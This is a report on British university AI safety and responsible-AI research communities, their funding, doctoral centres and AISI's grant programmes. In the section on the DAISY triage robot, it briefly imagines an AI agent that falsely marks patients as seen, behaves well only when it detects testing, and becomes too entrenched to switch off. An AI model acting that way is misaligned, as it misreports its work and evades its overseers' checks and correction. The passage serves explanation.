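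People move between these programmes and universities in more than one direction. Durham's group reports that members have taken part in MATS and gone on to study AI ethics at Cambridge, which fits the idea that these universities supply people to stronger centres. *Our Fellows*, from the Cambridge fellowship ERA, includes a PhD student from Warwick who was moving into AI governance and a UCL psychology graduate who also has a Cambridge degree. Another ERA fellow, Nathalie Kirch, was finishing a master's in Utrecht and about to start a PhD at King's, so King's gained a researcher through a Cambridge programme, but from the Netherlands rather than from another British student group.

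Nobody seems to publish how many members of British student groups finish a London programme and then take up a PhD or a post at a British university outside Oxford and Cambridge, which is the figure that would settle the matter. LASR Labs' 90 per cent figure doesn't separate people who joined a company from people who returned to a university. Most people who started a PhD after a 2024 programme have not finished it.

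### The office in Shoreditch

Several of these programmes share an office that the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023 for people who work on AI safety. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who announced the office, wanted to support small organisations and researchers who had finished a training programme or a PhD and had nowhere to go next. They argued that universities and existing organisations had too few suitable jobs, and that people achieved less when they worked alone.

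It has since become a charity. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists its objects as advancing education in AI safety for the public benefit, through research and public debate, and protecting the public by contributing to the safe development, use, governance and regulation of AI. The register gives Hackney as its area of operation. LISA says its main project is still the office.

According to LISA, the residents include Apollo Research and BlueDot, and the building has housed programmes run by ARENA, LASR Labs, MATS, Pivotal and PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings people from other disciplines into AI safety. Long-term residents pay fees according to their circumstances, and a few short-term visitors use the office for free. Applicants need a record of good safety research or a convincing reference, as well as "cultural fit". Residents get desks, meals, help with immigration and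 regular talks.

Fox and colleagues reported that, early on, the office also had researchers who worked remotely for Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial and Edinburgh. Sharing an office could bring together people from Imperial and Edinburgh, whereas joint papers and grants have mostly failed to connect universities outside Oxford and Cambridge. But only a few of the residents would be from those universities. The founders also expected many visitors from America and Europe, and they named as partners three centres in the United States and Trajan House, an Oxford office that effective altruism organisations use.

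They chose London because the main frontier labs had offices there, the government had just set up its institute, and many skilled people in the city cared about AI safety but couldn't or wouldn't move to California. It was also easier to get visas for foreign researchers in Britain than in the United States. LASR Labs supports visa applications for participants without the right to work in the UK. British graduates therefore compete with applicants from other countries for places on these programmes.

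LISA has depended heavily on one donor. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, awarded it £1,268,000 in March 2025, after two earlier grants of £640,000 and £563,600 (Open Philanthropy, *London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025). The three grants total about £2.47 million, more than 60 per cent of the maximum possible cost of AISI's systemic safety grants.

The board also has strong links to America. Open Charities' *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six trustees in 2026, including Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR AI, a research group in California.

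Arcadia Impact, which supports the London student societies, at first had little to do with the LISA office. When asked in about January 2024 how the two organisations were related, it said they had no official connection and had not worked together on any project. It said its own events were for students and young professionals new to AI safety, whereas LISA was for people already doing research.

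That answer is out of date. Arcadia's website now lists LASR Labs as one of its own projects, and LASR Labs runs from LISA's office and directs visa questions to an Arcadia email address. Arcadia therefore helps support the reading groups at four London universities and runs a full-time programme in LISA's building that their members can apply to after graduating. Arcadia and LISA are still separate charities with separate premises, and there is no public sign that either controls the other. Their names are easy to confuse, though, because LISA's legal name is Safe AI London Ltd and Arcadia's old careers project was called Safe AI London.

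### Larger societies with other aims

Most students who join an AI society are not joining one of these groups. Imperial's AI Society has almost 700 members and ran a month-long hackathon (a competition to build software) with more than 600 participants, according to Watts in *Perfect forum*. Its founders want to help students build AI products and become entrepreneurs. Imperial's safety reading group had 10 to 20 people in 2022, so the general society now has at least 34 times as many members. The gap in active members must be smaller, because joining a society takes much less effort than attending a weekly discussion.

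The pattern is similar at other universities. UCL's society offers hackathons and meetings with recruiters, according to Students' Union UCL's *The Home of Artificial Intelligence at UCL*. The society at King's runs workshops and consulting projects for start-ups, according to KCLSU's *K.A.I. (King's AI society)*. Glasgow's society comes closest to safety, since Glasgow University SRC's *The Glasgow University Artificial Intelligence Society (GUAIS)* lists the responsible use of AI among the society's aims, but most of its activities teach practical skills.

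Edinburgh has a third kind of group. BAIS's *An Interdisciplinary Approach* invites students and local people to a pub discussion every Tuesday at eight about how organisations use AI and who gets a say in it. The discussion focuses on Responsible AI. AI Safety Hub Edinburgh meets the same evening at half past six, so a student could attend both. But having separate groups to discuss the harms of AI is a small example of the split between ethics and safety that Roytburg and Miller found among published researchers.

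The general societies once tried to form a national network. Students at Imperial helped to launch Students for AI, a non-profit for sharing resources, teaching and events among university societies across the UK, according to Ozaki Tan's *Coordinating the AI Gold Rush*. Its first members came from Imperial, UCL, LSE and Oxford, so it barely extended beyond London despite its national aim. Its first careers fair drew about 300 people and twenty companies. The student safety groups don't appear to have tried anything similar, even though they share courses and often career goals.

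### A national community, a London one or chapters of a movement

The organisers mostly describe their groups as local or worldwide. Edinburgh's group calls itself a hub for the surrounding areas and wants AI to benefit "humanity's long-term future". Durham's wants to connect its members to the wider field of AI safety. Parth Goyal, a founder of the St Andrews hub, called it "a movement". LISA's founders said they were building "a community and a movement" and wanted to give the field a home in London. None of these organisers describes their group as part of a British community, so the groups fail the test of a common name.

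London's student groups have more contact with one another than groups elsewhere do. Arcadia brings together students from four universities, the programmes recruit many people who already live nearby, and LISA gives graduates a reason to stay. Together these make a real student community in the city, at least around effective altruism, which partly fills the gap that Students for AI left. This community depends on a few paid staff, and its office depends on one foundation's grants. Student groups outside London share a curriculum but have almost no visible contact with one another.

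Many of these groups and programmes have links to effective altruism. The links appear in the history of the groups at Imperial, LSE and Warwick, in Arcadia's former name, in BlueDot's origins in Cambridge and in LISA's funding. LISA has also hosted a session for people coming from an effective altruism conference, and more than 120 people registered for a talk there by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. These links make the groups look like chapters of an international movement, as do their counterparts in Toronto and Queensland.

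But many of the students who come to these groups are not part of the movement. About 30 of the 33 people on Georgia Tech's 2022 course had no previous contact with the effective altruism society that ran it. Cardiff's society appeals to students with no technical background and offers sessions on law and on American, European and Chinese policy. Durham has taught a session on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and US-China relations. A student could attend all of these and join the civil service or a law firm without adopting effective altruism or ever hearing of LessWrong. The word "chapter" describes where a group gets its teaching, and perhaps its money, more accurately than what its members believe.

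The strongest argument for a national community is that students from different British universities later meet in London. A Durham graduate and a Bristol graduate on the same LASR team could write a paper together and then start PhDs in different cities. If enough people did this, the London programmes would be training a generation of British academics who knew one another, much as summer schools do in mathematics. A few such pairs a year would outnumber the three joint projects among the universities that won AISI's systemic grants. Someone could look for these pairs in the published lists of programme alumni by recording where each person had studied and where they went next.

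Student groups may not last long enough to build ties on their own. Most organisers graduate within three or four years, and a group with only one or two organisers can disappear over a summer. Groups that include PhD students and invite local researchers to speak have a better chance of lasting, because those people stay longer and can teach new organisers. The Edinburgh and Durham groups do both, and of the groups outside London, they come closest to being part of their universities' research.

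## Trustworthy and responsible AI in British universities

Student groups outside London have almost no visible contact with one another, but many professors at the same universities have worked together for years. Since 2020 UKRI has funded national programmes on "trustworthy" and "responsible" AI. Southampton, York and Nottingham run large parts of this work, though they barely appear among the careers and courses that lead to AISI. If universities outside Oxford and Cambridge already have a research community concerned with harm from AI, it is most likely to be in these programmes, and a funder who searched only for "AI safety" would miss much of it.

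### Trustworthy Autonomous Systems

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, senses its surroundings and makes decisions with little or no human control. In 2020 UKRI put £33 million into the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme, on making such systems trustworthy. It gave £12 million of this to a hub at Southampton, with King's and Nottingham as partners, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). More than 60 outside organisations joined the hub, including BAE Systems, the BBC and Unilever.

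The programme also funded research groups called nodes, each with its own theme. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists six: functionality at Bristol, governance and regulation at Edinburgh, resilience at York, trust at Heriot-Watt, verifiability at Leicester and security at Lancaster. Each could have partners. Heriot-Watt's included Imperial and Manchester, according to Heriot-Watt University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. Neither Oxford nor Cambridge led the hub or a node.

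A seventh node, on responsibility, was also planned. The University of Southampton's *Chair in Emerging Technologies, Susan Gourvenec, part of leadership team* (2020) still listed it in June 2020, but it was missing when UKRI announced the awards. There may have been enough money for it. Lancaster's security node cost about £3 million and ran from November 2020 to April 2024, according to Cranfield University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security*. Six nodes at that price would have used £18 million of the £21 million left after the hub.

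Researchers discussed questions of responsibility anyway. TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), the programme for a two-day event in London, includes a session on who is responsible for decisions made by AI in healthcare, with speakers from York, Edinburgh and Southampton. Another session, on whether the people accountable for medical AI know enough to manage it, had speakers from Edinburgh, Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Carnegie Mellon. A third, on regulating social robots, had speakers from Bristol and Heriot-Watt.

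Those three sessions connect six pairs of British universities, whereas AISI's systemic grants connected only three pairs among the universities outside Oxford and Cambridge. The comparison favours TAS, because its organisers had good reason to showcase collaborations and people can share a session without having worked together. But the wider programme supports the same conclusion. Its speakers came from 15 British universities, with only one each from Oxford and Cambridge.

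UKRI set out to build a "coordinated multidisciplinary UK research and innovation community", and by 2024 Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton, director of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub, was writing of "the TAS community we have created over the last 3 years". No British programme on alignment has made a comparable claim about universities. Ramchurn was addressing people at a celebration of the £33 million publicly funded programme, so his use of "community" is weak evidence that one exists. The joint sessions are better evidence.

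### Responsible AI UK

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) followed in 2023 with £31 million, and UKRI later added £4 million. Southampton leads it, with Ramchurn as chief executive. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* lists the other universities involved as King's, UCL, Queen's Belfast, Nottingham, Cambridge, Glasgow and Swansea. It describes a five-year programme, while UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* describes a four-year one.

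It awards grants as well as doing research, and the largest show what it means by responsible AI. Three "keystone" projects received about £3.5 million each, more than 17 times the maximum for one of AISI's systemic grants. Marion Oswald at Northumbria leads one on AI in policing and the courts, where a tool's error in one part of the system can have serious effects in another. She warned that "a miscarriage of justice is only a matter of time". Maria Liakata at Queen Mary leads one on the limits of large language models in medicine and law. Simone Stumpf's team at Glasgow is building tools that let people with no background in AI check a system for bias and invented facts.

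All three deal with systems that are in use or nearly so, and with harm to identifiable people. None is about a system that resists human control. Ramchurn was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, but RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives his main focus in that role as sustainability.

The annual report counts 157 publications and 103 collaborations, and says the programme has "engaged" 108 universities. The last figure is hard to interpret because a university could qualify by sending one person to a workshop, and the report does not separate British universities from foreign ones. The funding figures are also imprecise. The report gives £1.9 million in further funding, based on what grant holders reported through the Researchfish system, but elsewhere estimates at least £3 million.

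RAi UK has a stronger claim to be holding a community together through its meetings. Its brief includes coordinating the country's AI research networks, hubs and doctoral centres, according to the University of Southampton. It organised the first UK AI Research Symposium in 2025. The next is on 24 November 2026, and a programme-wide meeting follows in January 2027, according to RAi UK. AI safety researchers have no British event of this kind. A yearly meeting that people attend without a grant would be a good sign that the community could outlast its funding.

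RAi UK may also be widening its subject. Bashar Nuseibeh, a software engineer at the Open University who became RAi UK's head of research in July 2025, has promised more work on "dependable and trusted AI engineering". That would bring RAi UK's work closer to that of the engineers at York.

### The EPSRC hubs and SOFAIR

In 2024 EPSRC set up nine AI hubs with £80 million between them. The Erlangen AI Hub lists their members:

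| Hub | Subject | Lead | Other universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erlangen | Mathematical foundations of AI | Oxford | Aberdeen, Durham, Imperial, Queen Mary, Southampton |
| Prob_AI | Probabilistic AI | Lancaster | Bristol, Cambridge, Edinburgh, Manchester, Warwick |
| INFORMED-AI | Limits, reliability and privacy of AI | Bristol | Cambridge, Durham, Imperial |
| AIchemy | Chemistry | Liverpool and Imperial | Cambridge, Southampton |
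| AI4CI | Collective intelligence | Bristol | Bath, Cardiff, Exeter, Glasgow, UCL, Ulster |
| Gen AI | Generative models | UCL | Cambridge, Cardiff, Edinburgh, Imperial, King's, Manchester, Oxford |
| APRIL | Electronics | Edinburgh | Bristol, Cambridge, Glasgow, Imperial, King's, Newcastle, Queen's Belfast, Sheffield |
| CHAI | Cause and effect in healthcare AI | Edinburgh | Exeter, Imperial, King's, Manchester, UCL |
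| National Edge AI | Protecting AI on local devices from cyber attack | Newcastle | Cardiff, Durham, Hull, Imperial, Lancaster, Queen's Belfast, St Andrews, Southampton, Swansea, Warwick, West of Scotland |

Universities outside Oxford and Cambridge lead eight of the nine hubs, and three hubs include neither university. The hubs' membership forms a dense national network, with Imperial in seven and Cambridge in five. But most of the hubs exist to build better AI or to apply it, and only about four give reliability, explanation or security as a main aim. York, Nottingham and Heriot-Watt, all central to TAS, belong to none of them. The hubs connect universities that are strong in machine learning rather than those that have specialised in whether people can trust it.

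SOFAIR, the Science of Fundamental AI Research lab, is a smaller and newer consortium. UCL leads it, with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh as partners. EPSRC announced SOFAIR and an Oxford-led lab called BOLD in June 2026, promising them up to £60 million in total. According to UKRI, each gets about £8 million at first, and the rest depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. Each lab has £2 million set aside for at least ten doctoral students.

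SOFAIR aims to produce open-source AI that runs on ordinary hardware, so that Britain depends less on a few large companies. It plans to build a general-purpose model as a test-bed, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI*. Safety is only an indirect concern. David Barber of UCL, who leads the lab, complains that current systems give inaccurate answers, and Mirella Lapata of Edinburgh hopes for systems that are "more reliable, more transparent", in the University of Edinburgh's announcement. People who study catastrophic risk might even worry about a publicly funded project to spread capable models more widely, since nobody can withdraw an open model after its release.

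SOFAIR shares members with other British AI research bodies. Barber also directs the Gen AI hub (Gen AI Hub, *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible*), and all four SOFAIR universities belong to that hub. Two of the Oxford members also have roles elsewhere: Michael Bronstein leads the Erlangen hub, and Yarin Gal has been a research director at AISI. Edinburgh is the only member outside London, Oxford and Cambridge. SOFAIR's membership is a fair guide to where the main British network in general-purpose AI lies, and it supports the view that universities elsewhere are an extension of that network.

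### Two doctoral centres

Public money also funds PhD training in AI that is meant to be safe. King's and Imperial have trained students since 2019 at the centre for Safe and Trusted AI, which King's leads. York runs SAINTS, whose full name used to be Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems. Both programmes last four years, but "safe" means something different in each.

*Training the next generation of experts*, from the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI at King's College London and Imperial, calls a system safe "when we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour". The centre relies mainly on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and statements that a computer can reason about. Researchers can check these rules and sometimes prove that the system will never break them. The centre considers a system trustworthy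 if the average user can have "well-placed confidence" in it. A description by King's leaves out "well-placed", so a system could count as trustworthy even if it didn't deserve users' confidence.

The centre advertised 12 funded places for 2022 and took 20 students into its fifth cohort in October 2023 (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2023). Its news pages mention no later cohort. In July 2024, 52 students from all five cohorts and associated projects attended its annual retreat, up from 41 the year before.

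The students' research goes well beyond the centre's definition. Patrick Henriksen, the centre's first graduate, wrote his thesis on verifying and repairing neural networks. Alexander Goodall works on stopping a learning system from taking dangerous actions, Madeleine Waller studies whether methods for reducing bias are legal, and Muhammad Malik studies what farm workers think of fruit-picking robots. Francis Rhys Ward, who directed Imperial's effective altruism group, was in the 2020 cohort, so at least one person belonged to both the centre and the student movement.

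The centre doesn't publish a table of where its graduates go, but two can be traced through its news pages. Richard Willis was to become a postdoctoral researcher on an AISI-funded project about cooperation in systems of AI agents, probably the one at King's. Mackenzie Jorgensen finished a thesis on the social harms of AI, and a Dr M. Jorgensen, apparently the same person, later co-wrote evidence to Parliament for Northumbria's keystone project. Both seem to have stayed in British universities, one funded by AISI and the other by RAi UK. Two graduates are too few to establish a pattern, and news pages seldom mention those who leave academia.

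SAINTS came out of safety engineering. In 2018 Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity concerned with engineering safety, set up the Assuring Autonomy International Programme with the University of York. The programme's staff developed methods for arguing that a machine-learning component, or a whole autonomous system, is safe enough to use. According to the Foundation, they then concluded that the field needed a supply of PhD graduates. SAINTS is one of 12 AI centres that share £117 million, and it took its first students in 2024. UKRI (2023) put the planned total at 60 students.

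According to the University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Lifelong Safety Assurance*, a safe system brings its benefits "without introducing harm as the systems and their environments evolve". Evidence of safety therefore has to be kept up for as long as a system is in use, rather than established once. In a hospital, for example, new equipment arrives, patients get older and staff learn to take shortcuts. The University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS* explains that NATS, a partner of the centre that runs air traffic control, needs approval for its systems before it uses them and continual checks afterwards.

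York's students also study how to pass control safely between people and machines, and how people can supervise AI effectively. These subjects are close to the concerns of alignment researchers, but York studies them in particular settings, such as cars, hospital wards and control rooms. The centre offers secondments to regulators and expects its graduates to work in universities, industry and policy. Its first students will not finish before about 2028, so it is not yet known where they will work.

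The University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023) advertised SAINTS as the country's first and only multidisciplinary PhD programme "focused solely on the safety of artificial intelligence". King's and Imperial had by then been training students for four years at a centre with "safe" in its name. The word "solely" makes York's claim defensible, but the claim suggests that the two centres did not see themselves as parts of one national effort. York's label has since become broader, and for entry in September 2026 it was recruiting to a centre for "Safe AI Systems", according to SAINTS CDT's *UKRI AI CDT in Safe AI Systems (SAINTS)*.

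The doctoral centres give students from different universities a chance to meet. Students from King's and Imperial went to a conference in Bath for all the UKRI AI centres in October 2025. Their own summer school in July 2025 drew more than 60 people from Britain and abroad. Few of the student safety groups have anything similar.

### Four views of a triage robot

DAISY is a prototype robot that helps assess patients when they arrive at an accident and emergency department. Researchers at York developed it with doctors and patients of the York and Scarborough hospital trust. It tells patients how to measure their own vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, and asks about their symptoms. It then compiles a report for the staff, according to IHEEM, a professional body for healthcare engineers. York built a replica triage room in a laboratory to try out the robot, and a trial registered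 with ISRCTN was to test it on 100 patients at one hospital.

A verification researcher would want to know whether DAISY can ever break a rule. Suppose a neural network sorted patients into "urgent" and "can wait", and doctors insisted that anyone with chest pain and a very low oxygen reading must be urgent. The researcher would try to prove that the network follows this rule for every possible combination of readings and answers that includes those two signs. A verification program searches for one of these combinations that the network would label "can wait", which would be a fault. If the program can show that none exists, the rule holds for all such patients, including those nobody has tested.

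The same method can check that a small error in a pulse reading never changes the decision. It can't show that the rule was right, or that the patient put the oxygen sensor on properly. Proofs also become much harder as networks grow, which is one reason verification has had less effect on chatbots than on small control systems.

A safety engineer would begin by listing the ways DAISY could lead to patients being harmed. It might rate a seriously ill patient too low, or a tired nurse might stop reading anything except its summary. The engineer would then write a safety case, a structured argument that DAISY is acceptably safe for a stated use, such as adults who can walk in and who will still see a nurse. Each claim needs evidence from laboratory tests, the design of the form or records from the ward. If the hospital started using DAISY for children, the case would no longer apply and the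 engineer would have to write another.

The trial of 100 patients would add only a little to that case. Even if DAISY made no dangerous mistakes in 100 assessments, its true error rate could be as high as 3 per cent, by the usual statistical rule that no failures in *n* trials is consistent with a rate of up to about 3/*n*. At that rate, a department that saw 300 patients a day would have about nine errors daily. The trial was mainly designed to test whether patients accept the robot, though it also compares DAISY's reports with the clinicians' own.

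Researchers in responsible AI would ask which patients DAISY's mistakes affect. Suppose, with invented figures, that DAISY catches 92 of 100 urgent cases. If 90 of those patients speak fluent English and DAISY catches 86 of them, it finds 96 per cent of the urgent cases in that group but only six of the other ten, or 60 per cent. The overall rate of 92 per cent would hide this serious failure. These researchers would also ask whether patients can refuse the robot, and who is responsible if a patient dies after a nurse follows its report.

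They would also distrust the comparison with clinicians, because DAISY could agree with the staff and repeat their prejudices. The York team faced a version of this problem. According to the university, the hospital's records did not contain the triage assessments that the team needed as correct answers for training and testing.

Researchers who study the loss of human control would hardly consider DAISY a safety problem, because it can do little besides write a report, and the hospital can unplug it. They would have more questions about a hypothetical successor, a general-purpose AI agent trained to reduce waiting times that orders tests, assigns beds and manages the queue. It might learn to mark patients as seen before anyone had seen them. It might also behave well only when it could tell that it was being tested, so the safety engineer's evidence would not show how it behaves in normal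 use. Once every hospital in the region depended on it, nobody might be willing to switch it off.

Verification, assurance and responsible AI share people and projects, at least at York. The DAISY team worked with York's law school on the ethical questions it should ask at the design stage. *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in emergency triage*, by Townsend, Plant and colleagues, reports what clinicians thought of DAISY. The paper has authors from law, computer science and the hospital in York, and from engineering in Southampton. York researchers have also built an "ethics assurance case" for AI voice agents in healthcare, which uses the structure of a safety case to argue about ethics. The DAISY team seems to have had no need to consider loss of control while its robot only wrote reports.

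### The dispute over Bletchley

The four approaches came into open conflict over the AI Safety Summit that the government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit focused on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. According to King's College London's *Expectations for the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Carmine Ventre, director of King's Institute for AI and deputy director of the TAS hub, had asked a week earlier for the summit to deal with bias, transparency and accountability. He also wanted it to include "narrow AI", meaning systems built for a single task, as DAISY is.

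Many of the responsible AI researchers went to the AI Fringe, a set of events that other organisations held alongside the summit. King's College London's *AI Fringe hosts King's artificial intelligence experts* (2023) reported that King's staff in RAi UK spoke and ran sessions there, and that Sana Khareghani, RAi UK's policy lead, hoped the events would show the world the "depth and breadth" of British work on responsible AI.

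On 23 November, after the summit, King's College London published critical comments from several of its academics. Peta Masters argued that the leading developers had an interest in exaggerating their products' abilities and dangers, because this kept them "in the driver's seat" when governments made decisions. She considered misinformation the biggest current threat from AI. Juan Grigera objected that the summit had shut out the workers and communities whom AI affects most. Mercedes Bunz, who had contrasted the summit's long-term concerns with the work on responsible AI, pointed to algorithms the state already used. The exam regulator's algorithm had marked down disadvantaged students, and the policing minister had just endorsed facial recognition. She wanted a public list of every AI system in government.

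King's was not united. Raquel Iniesta, a statistician, thought the summit had beaten expectations and welcomed its agreement on testing advanced models before release.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, gave the fullest defence from someone who studies extreme risks. He wrote in the week after the summit, before King's published its comments, so he was answering the general criticism. In the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*, he argued that each generation of models had been much more capable than the last, and that future ones might help people to carry out large cyber attacks or design chemical weapons. He added that developers discover some abilities of new models only months after release. He concluded that governments need the power to inspect a system while a company is developing it, because it would be much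 too late to arrange this after the harm has happened.

He had worked on a review of the six largest AI developers, which found that none had followed all the practices the government recommended. He rejected voluntary self-regulation, complained that most of the world had been absent from Bletchley, and warned that extreme risks "must not distract" from bias, hate speech and misinformation. On each of these points he agreed with at least one of the critics at King's.

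The remaining disagreement is mostly about priorities. Masters's argument about motives is a good reason to check companies' claims about danger, but it can't show that the danger is unreal, since a company could profit as easily from a true warning as from a false one. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case depends on capabilities continuing to grow, and it does little to help a minister choose between an inspector for advanced models and one for welfare algorithms. The disagreement would be much smaller if the government could fund both.

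The summit's other defenders came largely from policy circles. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, wrote of "real, meaningful progress" in its *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events*, and was impressed that American and Chinese officials had shared a stage. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin of Oxford argued that the event had moved the world forward "for all the carping". The critics were at King's, and the defenders were mainly at Cambridge, Oxford and a think tank. This split may partly reflect the fact that King's asked its staff for comments and most universities did not, but it also fits the history of the early institutes at Oxford and Cambridge.

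The doctoral centre at King's and Imperial, by contrast, presented the summit's subject as one it had already worked on for years. It had been training students "in this space since 2019", according to UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *STAI CDT community members share their thoughts on the aims and outcomes*. That is true if safety means correct behaviour, but less clearly true of the risks discussed at the summit. Some of the centre's students, such as Ward, do study those risks.

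### A community, an older discipline or a series of bids

The two largest programmes share a core group of people. At least nine people on the 2024 TAS programme are also involved in RAi UK. Eight of them are at Southampton, King's or Nottingham, the three universities that ran the TAS hub. The ninth, Carolyn Ten Holter, is at Oxford and works with colleagues at Nottingham and Warwick on a project funded by RAi UK. The people who ran the hub have therefore stayed together through two large grants. They share a name, meet yearly and have former students in related jobs. Of the groups outside Oxford and Cambridge, they come closest to meeting all five tests of a community.

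The outer part of the network has lasted less well. King's list of RAi UK partners includes none of the six universities that led a TAS node. This could be due to timing, because the security node, and perhaps the others, still had money when the new programme began. It could also mean that Southampton chose new partners to suit a new call. The EPSRC hubs look even more like partnerships formed to suit particular calls. They have little in common apart from the funder, and a university such as Imperial can belong to seven of them because it has strong researchers in seven subjects.

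York is different again because its safety engineers had foundation funding before TAS existed and have their own methods, and industries such as air traffic control would need them even if UKRI lost interest in AI. They belong to an older discipline that has been extended to AI. Similarly, the verification researchers at King's and Imperial work in an international field that long predates the current interest in AI.

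The programmes therefore contain one fairly small community, two older disciplines and a number of consortia formed in response to calls for bids. Together they give a better picture of who studies harm from AI at British universities than the alignment grants do, but only a few of their members study advanced systems that might escape human control.

The end of the TAS grants makes it possible to check how much of this was a community. The security node's funding ran out in April 2024, and papers from the programme will have kept appearing for a year or two after that. If researchers at York, Edinburgh, Bristol and Lancaster are still writing papers together in 2027 without TAS funding, the programme created lasting ties between them.

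## The change from safety to security in government research policy

UKRI chose the words "trustworthy" and "responsible" for its programmes, and researchers at Southampton, King's and Nottingham have kept them through two large grants. The government, by contrast, dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute little more than a year after it opened. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. If academics had formed a community around "AI safety", the change should have affected them, either because money moved away from some subjects or because they began to describe their work differently.

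### What ministers said would change

Kyle's explanations were hard to reconcile. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said in a single sentence that the institute's work "won't change" and that it would have a "renewed focus". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). In a video report by Brooksl, he said he wanted to be honest with the public about the institute's actual work. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, also said it had focused on security from the start.

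Some of AISI's work did change. It gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. It also promised to work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research (a different body from LASR Labs, the London training programme).

Ministers also said that AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that his department dealt with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance. He therefore placed assurance, York's speciality, outside AISI along with fairness.

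Loss of human control, the worry that did most to start the field at Oxford and Cambridge, remained part of AISI's research after the renaming. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle listed it among the subjects the institute's scientists were studying and said, in some of his strongest language, that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

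The minister may have had political reasons for dropping the word "safety". Fortune (2025) likened his remarks to American warnings that same week against being too risk-averse about AI. If he wanted to please Washington, he could have changed the name without changing the research.

### Three calls for proposals

Under its old name, the AI Safety Institute, AISI invited research on more than security. Its 2024 guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, called for "sociotechnical research" on how society could cope with powerful AI over the next two to five years. The scope was "deliberately broad" and included education, the media, law, health and infrastructure. At the launch, ministers gave deepfakes, misinformation and cyber attacks as examples of the risks and spoke of "responsible and trustworthy" AI, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy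 uses AI to grow safely*.

Only part of that is security in the ordinary sense, so Kyle's "always" was wrong about the grants, though it may have been more accurate about AISI's own laboratory work. His claim about bias was better supported, because neither the scope of the call nor the launch announcement mentioned it.

The 2024 call also left out most alignment research, because it excluded "model safety", the AI Safety Institute's term for making the models themselves safer. A researcher who wanted to train a model not to deceive people would have been a poor fit for the institute's only grant programme.

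The Challenge Fund opened three weeks after the renaming. Ministers presented it as a national security programme, and the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* stressed misuse, critical infrastructure and human oversight. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* listed the fund's four areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. The security label therefore covered alignment, which Hogarth called a key question in "technical AI safety".

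Researchers could read the fund's scope as narrow or broad. UK AISI told applicants that it was "broadly constructed" and welcomed other topics on safe and secure AI. Three months later, UK AISI announced in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* that it had rewritten the priority areas to match its own research agenda. By then the fund had received more than a hundred applications from around the world, while the systemic grants had drawn more than 300 in six weeks from British-led teams alone. The narrower subject may have put some people off, but the difference may also reflect the fund's August deadline, which gave applicants no reason to hurry, and its initial policy of paying only at the end of a project.

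The Alignment Project followed in July 2025. In its research questions, UK AISI described the dangerous behaviour it wanted to prevent as actions "that pose risks to our collective security". AISI seems to have used the phrase loosely, to mean something close to everyone's safety, rather than in its diplomatic sense of states promising to defend one another. The questions would have attracted the same proposals from the same people if they had said "safety" instead of "security".

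The grants covered a narrow subject, alignment, but they were open to researchers "from computer sciences to cognitive science", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI wanted people from many disciplines and arranged its questions by field so that newcomers could find their own field. An economist could apply to use economics in alignment research, but not to study AI's effects on the economy.

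The table shows where some university subjects would fit, judging by the wording of the calls. AISI's reviewers may have been more generous in practice.

| Subject | Systemic grants, 2024 | Challenge Fund, March 2025 | Alignment Project, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control of AI systems | Mostly outside | Two of the four areas | The whole subject |
| Protecting models against misuse | Partly, through cyber attacks and deepfakes | One of the four areas | Mostly outside |
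| AI in courts, schools and the media | Inside | Possible as societal resilience | Outside |
| Safety assurance of a particular system | Inside, if it mattered to a whole sector | Possible for critical infrastructure | Mostly outside |
| Fairness and discrimination | Not mentioned, but possible within a sector | Outside AISI's stated remit | Outside |
| Economics and psychology | Inside | Possible as societal resilience | Inside, if applied to alignment |

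Universities outside Oxford and Cambridge led 13 systemic projects. The three on cooperation among AI agents would have had a fair chance of funding from the Alignment Project, and Imperial's work on running models confidentially could have gone to the Challenge Fund. Ulster's study of AI agents in judicial decisions would have been hard to fit into either programme.

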